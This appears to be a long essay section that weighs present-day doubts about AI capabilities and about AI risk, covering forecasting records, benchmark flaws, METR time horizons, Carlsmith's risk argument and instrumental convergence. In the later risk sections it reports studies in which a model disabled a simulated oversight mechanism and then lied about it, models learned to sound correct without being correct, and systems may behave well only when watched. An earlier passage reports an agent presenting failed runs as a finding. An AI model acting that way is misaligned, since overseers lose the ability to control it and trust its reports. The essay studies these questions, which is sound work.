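Famous cases are also a poor sample, because people remember an objection when it failed spectacularly or when its author argued well. Nobody collects the correct but unremarkable statements of engineers who said a machine would not work. The forecasts on the other side are no better a sample. About 70% of one collection that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

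Suppose a critic says today that language models cannot do a certain task. Our estimate of the chance that this will still look right in twenty years depends on which earlier claims we compare it with. Six might serve as a guide: Lovelace on originality, Bar-Hillel on translation, Dreyfus on ordinary language, Minsky and Papert on deeper networks, Fodor and Pylyshyn on new combinations, and Bender and Koller on sums. Minsky and Papert's guess lasted 17 years and Bender and Koller's less than one. The other four lasted more than twenty years.

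| Reference class | Claims | Unrefuted after 20 years | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Made before 1970 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| All except Lovelace's | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| About neural networks | 3 | 1 | 33% |

If we ask instead whether the claim will ever fail, the estimate is 100%, because all six eventually failed at least in part. The estimates also depend heavily on which claims are counted. One more surviving claim about neural networks would raise the last row from 33% to 50%. Lovelace's claim lasted a century largely because nobody had built a machine that could test it, which is a reason to leave it out. The list includes Bender and Koller's claim about sums because it failed, but omits their test with photographs, which nobody has run.

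Armstrong and colleagues complain that forecasters who argue from past cases rarely justify grouping those cases together. They suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test fairly well, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it. The 17 years in the table do not pass, because Minsky and Papert's guess might have failed much sooner if researchers had taken up the earlier versions of backpropagation when they appeared. A track record is most useful when we know why the earlier claims failed and can check whether the same reason applies again.

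### Questions to put to an objection

1. Is the objection about what any machine could do, what one method can do, when something will happen, or what goes on inside the machine? If the critic doesn't say, each version needs its own answer.
2. What result would show that it is wrong, and by what date? Without an answer, it may be good philosophy, but it is not a forecast.
3. What does the critic assume without defending it? One way to find out is to apply the argument to a method the critic did not have in mind, such as learning in place of hand-written rules.
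4. Has anyone demonstrated the obstacle, by a proof or by serious attempts that failed, or has the critic only been unable to think of a way round it?
5. Did the critic set the standard before seeing the result, and do people meet it?
6. With which earlier cases are people comparing the objection, and how much does the estimate change if they choose others?

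## Weighing present doubts about what AI can do

The most sweeping objection still made is that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith first made this claim in a 2022 book and defend it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). As materialists, they do not credit the mind with anything beyond physics. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a human being who lives in a changing world. Like Lucas, they claim a limit in principle, but theirs concerns how people cope with everyday life rather than a single sentence of logic.

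### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The argument depends on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times gets about the same average as 6,000 people who roll once each.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next is left with 90% of the original sum (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), a loss of about 5% a round. Suppose everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds. The expected wealth is about £13,150, yet a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence left. Only about 14% of players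 come out ahead, and a few very lucky ones hold nearly all the money.

The mathematical guarantees of machine learning depend on new cases coming from the same source as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the future keeps departing from any sample of the past, and a low error rate in training does not guarantee a low one later. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to such novelty without preparation, and conclude that no machine will have it.

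The argument is weakest where it moves from "no guarantee" to "failure". People have no guarantee either, since they too learned from a limited past in the same changing world, yet Landgrebe and Smith agree that people cope. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that a brain does not work by running a mathematical model, and that simulating one would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. But a machine can match a person's skill without simulating the person, as AlphaGo did in Go. Dreyfus also saw the brain's equations as an obstacle, and neural networks succeeded without them.

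Non-ergodicity also does not make a problem impossible for a computer to solve. A short program can calculate that a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies that wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and gains about 0.6% a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, but this means that the example explains their definition without supporting their conclusion.

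"General intelligence" names no particular task, and they count language models as "partial models", so most of what a machine might do is compatible with their thesis. Their one forecast is that machines will fail tests that are constantly renewed and kept out of training, because machines cannot handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or part of a word). Taken literally, that claim about new sequences has long been false. Lake and Baroni's 2018 networks got more than 99% of randomly chosen new commands right, and almost every long message people send to a chatbot is new.

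A more charitable reading is that machines will fail in situations that call for a new kind of response. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, is a reasonable test of that, because it puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to discover the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 99.9% and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions. It also notes that the ARC Prize team does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. These differences in setup are good reasons to distrust the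 comparison with older models, but Astra still mastered environments that were unfamiliar to it.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these environments were not novel enough. But if they treat every success as evidence that the situation was not really new, no performance could count against their forecast. They avoid the opposite mistake by saying plainly that flawed benchmarks and failed tests would not prove their thesis.

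### A proof that human behaviour cannot be learned

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues announced a formal proof that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows too quickly with the size of the problem for any computer to finish. They concluded that AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

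Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof and then objects to it. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose a method exists that studies examples of situations and what people do in them, and efficiently finds a program of limited length that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance.
2. Take a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. Given some examples, decide whether a short program can predict them all perfectly or whether no short program does better than guessing.
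3. Give those examples to the method. If the program it finds beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if not, none does.
4. The method would therefore solve the intractable problem, so the method cannot exist.

The flaw is in step 3. The examples in the hard problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, but the method only had to learn human behaviour. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, produces examples that no method can learn from, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is that hard to learn.

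Guerzhoy shows the flaw by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Every step still follows, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The same argument would even make it impossible to learn whether a picture is lighter or darker than mid-grey. The proof establishes only that no method can learn everything, which theorists have known for decades.

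One could try to repair the argument by saying that people can carry out any algorithm, including the ones that scramble. Guerzhoy answers that people would need pen and paper for most algorithms. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. If they don't, the task becomes artificial, like predicting an encrypted message without the key. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour can't be learned, not that he has shown it can be.

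### Do errors pile up?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks that recognise images, has argued since 2023 that language models have a fatal weakness. They write one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of leading the answer irretrievably astray, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with this probability:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun thought that this was a limit of the method that could not be fixed without a major redesign, and he favours systems that plan with a learned model of the world.

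The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that nothing ever corrects them. A model that writes out its reasoning can detect a mistake and go back, and a coding agent can run its program and detect a crash. Even crude correction greatly reduces the error rate. Suppose a system tries each step three times and accepts the majority answer. If the tries are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for a single try.

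| Probability of a fatal error per step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.03% (majority of three tries at 1%) | 97% | 74% |

Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so voting helps less than the last row suggests. The table still shows that the outcome depends on how far *e* can fall, which the formula does not determine.

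The best measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a range of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this "time horizon" at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 the horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40.

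METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

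LeCun's formula can express this progress. If the risk of a fatal error is constant for each minute of human work, a horizon of 110 minutes implies a risk of about 0.6% a minute, and a horizon of 40 hours implies about 0.03%. So the risk has fallen roughly twentyfold in under two years, without the redesign that LeCun thought necessary.

These figures are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR sometimes has to estimate how long the longest tasks would take a person. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that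 a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Even if the newest horizon alone were 2.3 times too long, it would still be more than nine times o3's.

LeCun's worry keeps some force because a model's horizon is the length of task it completes only half the time. Assuming the same constant risk of error, a model with a 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Leaving a model alone for a week requires far fewer errors, or a good way to catch them.

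### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that models' reasoning collapses on harder puzzles. To raise the difficulty in small steps, they used four puzzles and a simulator that checked every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

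"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, with similar models that answer directly. The models that answered directly did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain level of difficulty, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that level, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Landgrebe and Smith cite the paper as evidence that machines cannot cope with what is new to them.

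Within days, Alex Lawsen raised two objections in a comment he wrote with Claude Opus. The first was that the models had to list every move, and fifteen discs take 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens a move, that is well over 300,000 tokens, several times the models' limit. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, models wrote it correctly. The second objection was about a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat and the rules restrict who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving it.

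The objection about output limits applies only to the largest towers. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, which fit easily, and the models were already failing there. But a sudden collapse may reflect the puzzle more than the models' reasoning, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. By LeCun's formula, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete eight discs 77% of the time, ten discs 36% and twelve discs less than 2%, even though its accuracy at each move stays the same. This does not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which is still the most interesting result in the paper.

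Later tests partly supported each side. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models still failed at about eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. But once the researchers removed the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. That November, a team at the company Cognizant used language models to solve a twenty-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system asked for one move at a time and chose each one by vote.

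The Cognizant result refutes any claim that language models cannot carry out a long procedure reliably. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because people had chosen the strategy and divided up the work, much as Newell and Simon sorted the essential operations for their program before it started. Apple's test also requires dictating 1,023 correct moves in one go, without touching the discs or going back to correct a slip. Few people could do this, and nobody concludes that the rest cannot reason.

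### What benchmark scores leave out

More practical critics accept that benchmark scores are high but doubt that they mean much. They most often cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

In February OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description did not mention, so it rejected correct solutions that used any other name. Such faults understate what models can do. But OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and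 Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of some problems or their solutions from memory, which inflates their scores.

The two errors do not fully cancel out. About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that solved every fair problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. Near that score, a higher result may show only that a model has memorized more of the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and Landgrebe and Smith mention the leading models' initial scores of about 23% as a striking contrast. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some of the tests are so lax that they accept incomplete work, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation. These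 two sets are not unusual. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reached verdicts on four more benchmarks in October and judged three of them flawed.

### Trials on real work

A better test of usefulness is to give models real jobs and judge the results as an employer would. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

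They stress that 65% is still a failing score, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 studied many of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to read.

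In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Benchmarks had not shown this large difference, since the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

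"No task" sounds worse than it is, because Epoch drops tasks once a model can do them, so the tasks that remain are always ones that models fail. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the trial when Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The averages are more informative, and the best one rose by 17 points between the two rounds.

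Other trials also find that models lag where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the error formula, since a model can correct only the mistakes it can recognise. In 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found that the best agent completed only 2.5% of real freelance projects in its test to an acceptable standard. That figure is too old to describe the models of late 2026, but the reasons for failure are familiar. In 45.6% of the failed submissions, the work was below a professional standard.

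Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its release and wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it "almost" meets this definition. He finds the remaining gaps hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

### Brooks on robot hands

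Mollick's definition leaves out physical work, where the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects the largest disappointment. In a 1988 magazine column, republished in 2025 as *AI: great expectations*, Brooks described how demonstrations of factory robots had attracted investors without showing the cost of programming the robots and fitting them into a production line. The robots proved useful, but less so than the business plans had projected. He sees the same pattern in the current enthusiasm for humanoid robots.

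Brooks's technical argument, from September 2025, is about touch. Companies hope humanoid robots will learn to use their hands from videos of people working. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video records nothing of what they sense. Brooks argues that speech and image recognition succeeded after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture the right data, and that no such tradition exists for touch. He also warns that a full-sized walking robot stores so much energy to stay upright that it is dangerous to stand near one when it falls.

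The best reply is that many jobs may not require a human sense of touch. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots, which have simple grippers and learn partly from their own attempts, had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. A robot can also learn what works by practising, without a recording of what a hand feels. But both tasks tolerate mistakes, and these robots were not humanoids. Brooks's argument concerns one way of building one kind of machine, and nobody has yet shown a humanoid robot with dexterity close to a person's.

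Brooks's column also shows how a sceptic can be right about timing and still miss where a technology is heading. In 1988 he made fun of Bernard Widrow, a Stanford professor, for predicting in 1962 that people would soon talk to neural networks in English instead of programming. People now do this. Brooks admits that he exaggerated what Widrow had written, but he still considers the prediction unwarranted at the time, since fulfilling it took decades of research and more than a billion times as many weights as Widrow's planned machine had.

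### Which old objections these resemble

Van Rooij and colleagues' proof is closest to Lucas's. Both apply a sound theorem to people using a premise that nobody has established. Lucas assumed that the mind knows it is consistent, and van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest pattern a computer can generate. Their conclusion may still be true, although the argument for it has been refuted.

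Landgrebe and Smith argue, as Dreyfus did, that if nobody can write down the model, no computer can do the task. The history of translation, Go and conversation counts heavily against that inference. They are right that a machine's results on a fixed test are little evidence of how it will do when conditions change, and the taxi networks that lost their way when they met detours illustrate this well. That is a reason to test machines under new conditions, but not to expect them always to fail.

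The nearest precedent for LeCun's and Apple's objections is Minsky and Papert's book, whose theorems were correct but whose guess about other networks was wrong. LeCun's formula is true of any system that cannot correct itself, and Apple's puzzles exposed a real weakness in the models of early 2025. Both objections should therefore count as partly right, although the claim that no modest change would help has already proved false.

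The doubts about benchmarks and robots resemble the part of Bar-Hillel's argument that lasted longest, his warning that the last fifth of a job may be the hardest. Fable 5.2 scores 82% on Epoch's tasks, which puts it about where that last fifth begins. But translation had to wait for a method Bar-Hillel had not imagined, whereas present methods are still improving from month to month. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to hand his own job over to AI and it failed every task, but he expects that to change by the end of the decade.

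## Weighing present doubts about the danger of AI

Doubts about what AI can do are logically separate from doubts about whether it is dangerous. Yann LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence one day, but not to take over. Norbert Wiener feared that even machines no cleverer than their operators could be dangerous if they acted too fast for anyone to stop them. The argument that capable machines will lead to catastrophe has several steps, and a sceptic can reject any one of them.

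### From capability to catastrophe

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lists six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gives each a probability for the period up to 2070, on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

1. People become able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion (65%).
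2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
3. Systems with the aims their makers intended are much harder to build than "misaligned" ones, which have other aims but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. This goes so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

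Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. He calls these numbers subjective and unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Splitting an outcome into a long chain of required steps can make almost anything look unlikely, because each added step multiplies the total probability by a number below one. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites writers who think people misread the case for danger as one such chain, when there are many possible paths to catastrophe. Three independent paths, each with a 5% probability, would give a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe. Real paths share steps, since most need very capable machines, so adding paths raises the total by less than it would if they were independent.

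Each of the four main risk-sceptical arguments denies a different part of Carlsmith's list:

| Argument | What it denies |
| --- | --- |
| AI is too far off to matter | Step 1, for the foreseeable future |
| Intelligence brings no wish to dominate | Step 4, and in its best version step 3 |
| General AI is impossible | Step 1, for ever |
| Institutions and slow adoption will contain the harm | Step 5, and the part of step 2 about use |

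The list covers only machines that escape control. When people use AI to attack one another, steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary, because the bad intentions are human.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives three conditions for a loss of control: the machine must be able to undermine human control, must tend to do so, and must be deployed where it has the opportunity. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, so the report is a good guide to where there is agreement. It concludes that current systems cannot cause a loss of control, though they are improving in relevant ways. It finds no agreement on how likely such a loss is, with some experts considering human extinction plausible and others dismissing it.

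The finding about current systems is becoming outdated. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By November 2026, the best models could finish week-long tasks about half the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated in August that capabilities were insufficient, but it cites the earlier report for this, so it adds little independent support.

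### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In the interview, *The case against killer robots* (now on Jezebel's website), he guessed that the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years and said he didn't know "how to productively work on that". Fortune (2016) reported that he was happy for committees to study the risk as long as he did not have to sit on one.

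Ng's claim about wasted effort is a better argument than his forecast. It is hard to protect people from a machine when nobody knows how it will work. Someone who had tried to make AI safe in 1960, for example, would probably have written safeguards for symbolic programs, and those safeguards would be of little use for a neural network.

The forecast has held up poorly. In his own written version, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng gives his reason: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He thought AI was still very limited and that almost all its value came from learning with labelled examples. In May 2026 a general-purpose model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood since 1946. That result removes Ng's reason for his prediction about evil AI, though it does not refute the prediction itself. The claim about wasted effort failed sooner. Twenty-two months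 after the interview, OpenAI described the boat that went in circles, which gave researchers a real fault to study.

Ng also tied the danger of AI to sentience, which it does not require. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he saw no clear path to a sentient AI. None of Carlsmith's steps mentions sentience, and the boat was not sentient.

He also complained that talk of evil robots was hiding the more serious problem of lost jobs. That complaint could be true even if the robots were a real danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds no empirical support for the general claim that discussing extreme risks distracts people from present harms.

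Doubts about timing have some historical support. For decades, Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were right that success was further off than enthusiasts thought. But nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over hundreds of years, and recent forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fear of AI confuses intelligence with motivation, since a system can be able to work out how to reach a goal without wanting to reach it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador attribute this confusion to human evolution, which gave people a survival instinct that leads to the impulse to dominate others. They argue that AI has no such instinct because it did not evolve. LeCun has added that even among people, the smartest person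 in a company does not automatically become the boss, as The Decoder reports in *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*.

*Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, gives a better version of this argument because it explains what AI systems will be like as well as what they will lack. It compares them with domestic animals. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates, whereas people decide which AI models to develop and release. Companies select for friendliness and accuracy because customers want those traits.

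The usual reply is that a machine can have a reason to seek power without having an instinct for it. Money, computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any aim, from curing a disease to making paperclips. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Suppose that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes in a random order, its favourite will be one of those three in 75% of cases. In those cases the machine has a reason to stay on, although none of the possible goals includes survival. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in 2021.

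But developers train a model towards particular behaviour rather than choosing its goals at random, so the resulting goals may belong mostly to the other quarter. Taking control of humanity also goes far beyond wanting to stay switched on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the informal arguments and the theorems and concludes that none establishes a form of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the conclusion about existential risk. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea but doubts that it predicts much, because we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

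The comparison with domestic animals is also incomplete, because breeders can select only for what they can see. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making them correct more often. In another, a model told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Because such an instruction encourages this behavior, the result shows that the model could behave this way, but not that it tends to.

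In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of this kind. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, measured all of it, and applied outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for self-preservation and for strategic deception "weakly plausible", their label for evidence that points towards a property but has serious gaps. The evidence on whether models can copy themselves without help was mixed. On balance, the evidence weighed slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues warn that their own rating of situational awareness depends more than any other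 on how one scores the studies, partly because a model may have memorised facts about itself.

Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence alone does not produce ambition. This refutes arguments that infer danger from intelligence alone, but not Wiener's warning, which did not depend on a machine wanting power. Pinker and LeCun's argument also resembles Samuel's reassurance that a machine has no will, and lacking a will turned out not to guarantee harmless behaviour.

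### If general AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith consider it "hyperbole" to say that humanity is building the tools of its own destruction, because they believe artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. If they were right, that would rule out one kind of machine, but their proof does not succeed, so it gives no reassurance about the danger.

Even a sound proof would be less reassuring than it seems. Carlsmith's first step requires only that machines outperform people at some set of tasks that bring power, and a machine could be better than any human at breaking into computer networks without being able to hold a good conversation. Landgrebe and Smith themselves complain that code written by language models too often causes outages, such as the failures at Amazon in March 2026. By their own account, then, a machine without general intelligence can already do expensive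 damage when people trust it too much.

The history of impossibility claims gives more reason to doubt this argument than the other three. Lucas's argument failed, and machines passed the limits that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had claimed for all digital computers. Someone who relies on such a claim for safety also has more to lose if it is wrong than someone who relies on it to predict a chess result.

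### Institutions and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will keep improving. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factories had electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm.

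Narayanan and Kapoor separate a machine's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability may grow without limit but think people can decide how much power to hand over, for example by giving an AI agent only the access its job requires and setting automatic cut-offs to stop it when something goes wrong. They also expect organisations to weed out bad systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of something important. Their analysis excludes military AI.

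The evidence on adoption mostly supports these doubts so far. Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports, citing Stanford's AI Index, that 88% of organisations use AI, but in nearly every business function fewer than 10% have put agents to work. Radiology offers a good test, because Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast, and Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

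The evidence on incidents is harder to interpret. The same AI Index counted 362 incidents in its latest year, up 55% from 233 in 2024. More people were using AI, and journalists were paying more attention, so the risk per use may have fallen. The count also mixes very different events, and a faked video is little evidence of whether a machine might escape control. The increase does show that institutions have not kept the total number of harms from growing.

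Slow adoption protects people only if AI must be widely adopted before it can do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledge that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepted their view of the labour market but not their confidence about safety. A company that develops AI can also avoid this delay by using a new model internally on the day it is ready.

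Kapoor and Narayanan propose to counter misuse through resilience, which means strengthening the targets instead of restricting the models. Programs have been finding software flaws faster than people for years, and defenders benefited because they could use these programs to test their own systems first. They argue that restricting models would help for only a few months, until freely available ones caught up. But they also say that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, that the United States is bad at the ordinary policymaking resilience needs, and that governments have "a lot left to do". They are therefore arguing that institutions could contain the harm if people invested in them, which is a weaker claim than that institutions will contain it.

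Early testing has a similar limit. It catches the robot that steals paperclips but may miss a system that behaves well whenever it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and point out that defenders can inspect a model's internals. Bengio and colleagues are less confident because models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment.

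Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making testable predictions. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, maintains that both predictions are already failing. Bengio and colleagues report only that, in experiments, AI-written content can change beliefs as well as human writing does. This shows AI matching people rather than outperforming them, and changing someone's belief is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

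The history of past technologies makes this the best supported of the four arguments, at least for the economy. That history is a weaker guide to a technology that might resist correction, because earlier technologies such as electricity did not.

### The record of past warnings

People who warn of danger have made bad forecasts too. I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. Muehlhauser quotes his cost estimate of 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million. Good reasoned that the hard part would be building a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard. One with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only slightly more. In 1965 he still thought it more likely than not that a machine far cleverer than any human would exist by 2000. His warnings depended on the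 same forecasts of capability as the enthusiasts' promises and failed for the same reason.

The best-known false alarm was about GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but released only a version about a twelfth of its size, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. In August two computer science graduates built a model of the same size. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

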